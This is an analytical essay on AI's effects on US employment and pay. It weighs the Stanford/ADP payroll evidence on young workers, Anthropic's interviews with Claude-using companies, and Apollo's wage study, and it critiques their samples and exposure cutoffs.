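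Brynjolfsson and colleagues use Claude data mainly to examine which kind of AI use is associated with the decline. They compared occupations by the share of related Claude use that was automated, the share that was augmentative, and the total amount of use. For people aged 22 to 25, one standard deviation more automation was associated with a fall in employment of about 10%. Neither augmentative use nor total use had a statistically significant relationship with their employment. Among workers aged 41 to 49, more augmentative use was associated with slightly higher employment. The fall associated with automation in the younger group was about 8% in newer data that included API traffic.

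These results support Massenkoff and McCrory's decision to give automated use more weight. The Forbes objection also applies to this part of the Stanford study, because people may delegate different tasks to Claude than to ChatGPT. It applies to a comparison of US states too. The decline for young people in the most exposed occupations was about 19% in the states with the most Claude use per worker and smallest in those with the least, but states that use a lot of Claude may simply have more technology companies. If Anthropic's data is unrepresentative, that would cast doubt on these explanations of the decline, but not on the decline itself.

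### Does the decline extend to the whole country?

A study that doesn't depend on data from one AI company can still have an unrepresentative sample. The Stanford sample comes from one payroll company, ADP, whose clients are not a cross-section of American employers. It has too many large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers, and too few shops, hotels and restaurants. It also contains more exposed occupations than the national workforce.

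Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their result against the American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024. The table shows how much faster or slower young people's employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| Industries | ADP payroll data (percentage points) | National survey (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
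| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

For the whole economy, the survey's gap is about a sixth of the payroll gap, and its margin of error includes zero. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services. Most of the difference comes from schools, hospitals and government offices, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed occupations. Some of that growth may be an artifact of the Census Bureau's 2024 change in how it weights the survey. Counting respondents without weights increases the survey's overall gap to 4.7 points, still far below the payroll gap of 13.2.

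Young people who would once have joined ADP's clients may be finding similar work elsewhere, for example at smaller companies. Part of the decline in the payroll data would then be a move from one set of employers to another. The 19% figure is therefore not a good estimate for the country, although a fall in office-based industries looks well supported. A Census Bureau study by Lee Tucker, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, also finds broadly similar patterns by age and industry in government administrative records.

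Even at face value, the gap is compatible with Yale's stable occupational mix. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in November 2022. A difference in growth of 21 percentage points for that group comes to at most

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.012,

or 1.2% of all jobs in the sample, over more than three years. A shift of that size would barely register among all the other changes in what Americans do for a living. Growth in less exposed jobs also made up for most of the decline, leaving total employment of people in this age group only 1.9% lower.

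Stanford and ADP now update their Canaries Dashboard monthly. According to Fortune (2026), it draws on data from 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. This makes it a better early-warning system for young workers than the CPS, provided that users remember it covers only employers that use ADP's payroll services.

### What companies that use Claude report

Statistics can show that firms are hiring fewer young people, but not why. In November 2026, Anthropic published *Working with AI* (Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a study based on interviews with employees and managers at companies that use its products. Microsoft's earlier study of Copilot has the same title. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the Anthropic study draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies, including law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds, trucking companies and AI startups.

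Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI. Only two described eliminating positions and laying people off, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026). *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from leaving jobs empty after people resigned. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an AI agent took over checks against its approval rules. Another decided it could manage without junior analysts because its executives could now query its databases themselves.

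Unemployment statistics would barely show a company's decision to cancel a vacancy, because nobody loses a job. Huxiu reports that nine companies also reduced outsourcing of work such as software development, customer service and legal services. Faisal adds that offshore contractors were among the first affected. The CPS does not count a contractor in Manila who loses an American client.

The interviews also suggest why employment has held up. Among the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output and 19% cut its costs. A company that produces more may need its existing staff to sell, check and deliver the extra work. One startup estimated that it would need four times as many employees without AI. But without AI it might not have been able to afford those people or to exist at all, so the estimate doesn't mean that AI destroyed three-quarters of its jobs.

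The Forbes objection applies more strongly to the interviews than to the March study when either is used as evidence about the whole economy. Every company interviewed was a Claude customer, although many used other AI tools too. Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory chose a varied set of companies rather than a representative sample of American business, and they had no comparison group of companies without AI. The "two-thirds of companies" figure also doesn't measure how much hiring was lost, because a company that canceled one vacancy counts as much as one that canceled a hundred. Managers may also prefer to attribute a smaller hiring plan to AI rather than to weak sales.

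The interviews are more useful for explaining how AI could reduce hiring without causing layoffs. That explanation matches the payroll data, which come from employers using any AI system or none. Neely cites a similar remark from outside Anthropic's sample by the finance chief of ServiceNow, a business software company, who told investors in October that efficiency gains meant "we're able to not hire as many people".

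Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring. By August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and hiring managers had begun to emphasize judgment and autonomy over technical knowledge. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for other employers. That may be true for software companies, but few businesses have reorganized their work around AI to the same extent, and even fewer can build the models they use.

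### Has AI affected pay?

Employers who can use AI for work they used to pay people to do might cut existing workers' pay instead of hiring fewer new ones. In the ADP records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI, for either young or older workers.

The researchers also looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires, because a change in who is employed can distort average pay. Among people of all ages who stayed, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs. Among new hires, starting pay showed no clear link with exposure for young people, but rose a little faster in exposed jobs for older people. These differences were all much smaller than the gap in employment.

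Pay may react later, since employers rarely cut salaries outright. The records also leave out bonuses, commissions, overtime, tips and shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed occupations. For example, the records would show no drop in pay for a sales representative whose commissions fell by a third.

Apollo's economists came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Edlich and Slok reported in July 2026 that real pay in highly exposed occupations had fallen 6.7% behind pay elsewhere, with no detectable effect on employment. They took pay from an annual government survey of 1.1 million workplaces and adjusted it for inflation. For exposure, they used Massenkoff and McCrory's scores. Their equation is

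log Wᵢₜ = α + β(Hᵢ × Aₜ) + γᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ.

Here Wᵢₜ is average real pay in occupation i in year t. Hᵢ is 1 if the occupation's observed exposure is at least 50%, and Aₜ is 1 for the years 2023 to 2025. The term γᵢ captures lasting differences between occupations, such as programmers earning more than clerks, and δₜ captures changes that affect every occupation in a given year. α is a constant and εᵢₜ is the error term. β is the extra change in pay in highly exposed occupations after 2022, which Edlich and Slok estimate at −0.067. This is a difference in the level of pay over the whole period, not 6.7 points off each year's raise, although they describe it as slower wage growth.

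### How solid is the 6.7%?

Only 11 of the 321 occupations count as highly exposed, and customer service representatives make up nearly half of the workers in those 11. The other occupations include programmers, data entry keyers and medical transcriptionists. Edlich and Slok repeated the analysis with two other cutoffs.

| Minimum exposure score | Highly exposed occupations | Estimated effect on real pay |
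|---|---|---|
| 40% | About 35 | −1.9% |
| 50% | 11 | −6.7% |
| 60% | 7 | −1.7%, not statistically significant |

The strictest cutoff in the table gives the smallest effect, which contradicts Edlich and Slok's interpretation that stricter cutoffs identify more heavily affected workers. The 50% row includes four occupations that the 60% row leaves out: database architects, financial analysts, software testers and statistical assistants. If each occupation counts equally, real pay in those four would have to have fallen about 15% behind to turn the 60% row's average of −1.7% into the 50% row's −6.7%. Edlich and Slok's own figures for 2022 to 2024 show declines of only 0.2% to 5.4%. Those figures cover fewer years than the main estimate, but only very unusual changes in the other years could close the difference.

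A more likely explanation is that the main estimate uses the exposure score itself, although Edlich and Slok describe a yes-or-no cutoff. Their results by type of work also suggest this, because they include an estimate for blue-collar occupations, though not a statistically significant one. A 50% cutoff would have made that estimate impossible, because none of the 11 occupations above it is blue-collar. If they did use the score itself, 6.7% would be the predicted difference in pay between an occupation with a score of 100% and one with a score of zero. No occupation scores above 75%. The 11 highly exposed occupations average about 63% and the others about 16%, so the implied difference in pay between the two groups would be about 3%.

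The same problem affects the most striking result, that AI hurt low earners most. Edlich and Slok report relative pay declines of 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and 24.3% in service occupations, with no significant effect in the highest-paid quarter. Their examples of service workers are childcare workers and police officers, whose exposure scores of 1% and 12% are too low to count as highly exposed. The only service occupation above the cutoff is medical transcriptionists, whose real pay fell by 1.5% between 2022 and 2024. Edlich and Slok warn that the service estimate comes from a small sample, and it is weak evidence that AI has cut service workers' pay by a quarter.

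Low-paid office workers could also have fallen behind other low earners for reasons other than AI. For instance, restaurants may have raised wages after the pandemic to attract staff. Data entry keyers would then fall behind cooks even if their employers had never bought AI software. Edlich and Slok acknowledge that the aftermath of the pandemic may explain part of their results.

Their figures for individual occupations show that pay changed little at first. Between 2022 and 2024, real pay fell in seven of the 11 highly exposed occupations and rose in the other four. On a simple average, it fell 0.9% in those 11 occupations and rose 0.4% across all 321. But pay rose 2.6% for customer service representatives, by far the largest of the 11 groups, and when the occupations are weighted by number of workers, average pay rose about 0.8%. This casts doubt on Edlich and Slok's statement that 5.8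 million workers are feeling the effects, and on their estimate that AI costs those workers $28 billion a year.

The employment result is also weaker evidence than it sounds for Edlich and Slok's conclusion that firms are holding down pay instead of cutting staff. They estimate that employment fell by about 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 11%. That range includes effects several times larger than anything in the March study. For service occupations, they even report a large and statistically significant fall in employment.

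Apollo's business is a weaker reason to doubt the paper than the problems with the cutoffs. Apollo manages investments, and the paper carries a notice that the firm may hold positions related to the views in it. That is relevant, but an investor could profit from either optimism or alarm about AI, and the notice does not show which result would benefit Apollo. Edlich and Slok also published the figures for each occupation, so anyone can check their conclusions.

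The Stanford evidence on pay deserves more weight because Brynjolfsson and colleagues can follow the same people over time, while Edlich and Slok see only one average per occupation and year. The two studies may also conflict less than their summaries suggest, since a pay lag of a few percent in exposed occupations would fit with the slower raises the Stanford researchers found among people who stayed in their jobs.

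### Claude data and wages

Researchers can combine Claude data with wage data, as Apollo's paper does, but the gaps in Anthropic's records remain. Those gaps can distort results more in a small group than in a large one. The March study's most exposed group includes a quarter of all workers, so one misplaced occupation usually makes little difference. In Apollo's group of 11 occupations, each counts for 9% of the average.

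Statistical assistants score 51%, just above Apollo's cutoff, and web developers score 48%, just below it. Between 2022 and 2024, real pay fell by 5.4% for statistical assistants and rose by 5.1% for web developers. If slightly different usage data had swapped the two, the average change in pay for the group above the cutoff would have gone from −0.9% to almost zero.

Edlich and Slok acknowledge relying on a single provider, but argue that this makes their exposure scores too low and their results conservative. That would follow only if the missing data lowered every score in the same way. Their own comparison suggests that it does not, because the Claude-based scores have a correlation of only 0.55 across occupations with scores based on Microsoft's Copilot, and the two sets of scores often differ on which jobs are more exposed. Edlich and Slok describe Anthropic as the only provider to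 have released usage data for research, but their paper also includes the Copilot scores. Repeating the wage analysis with those scores would show how much the result depends on using Claude data.
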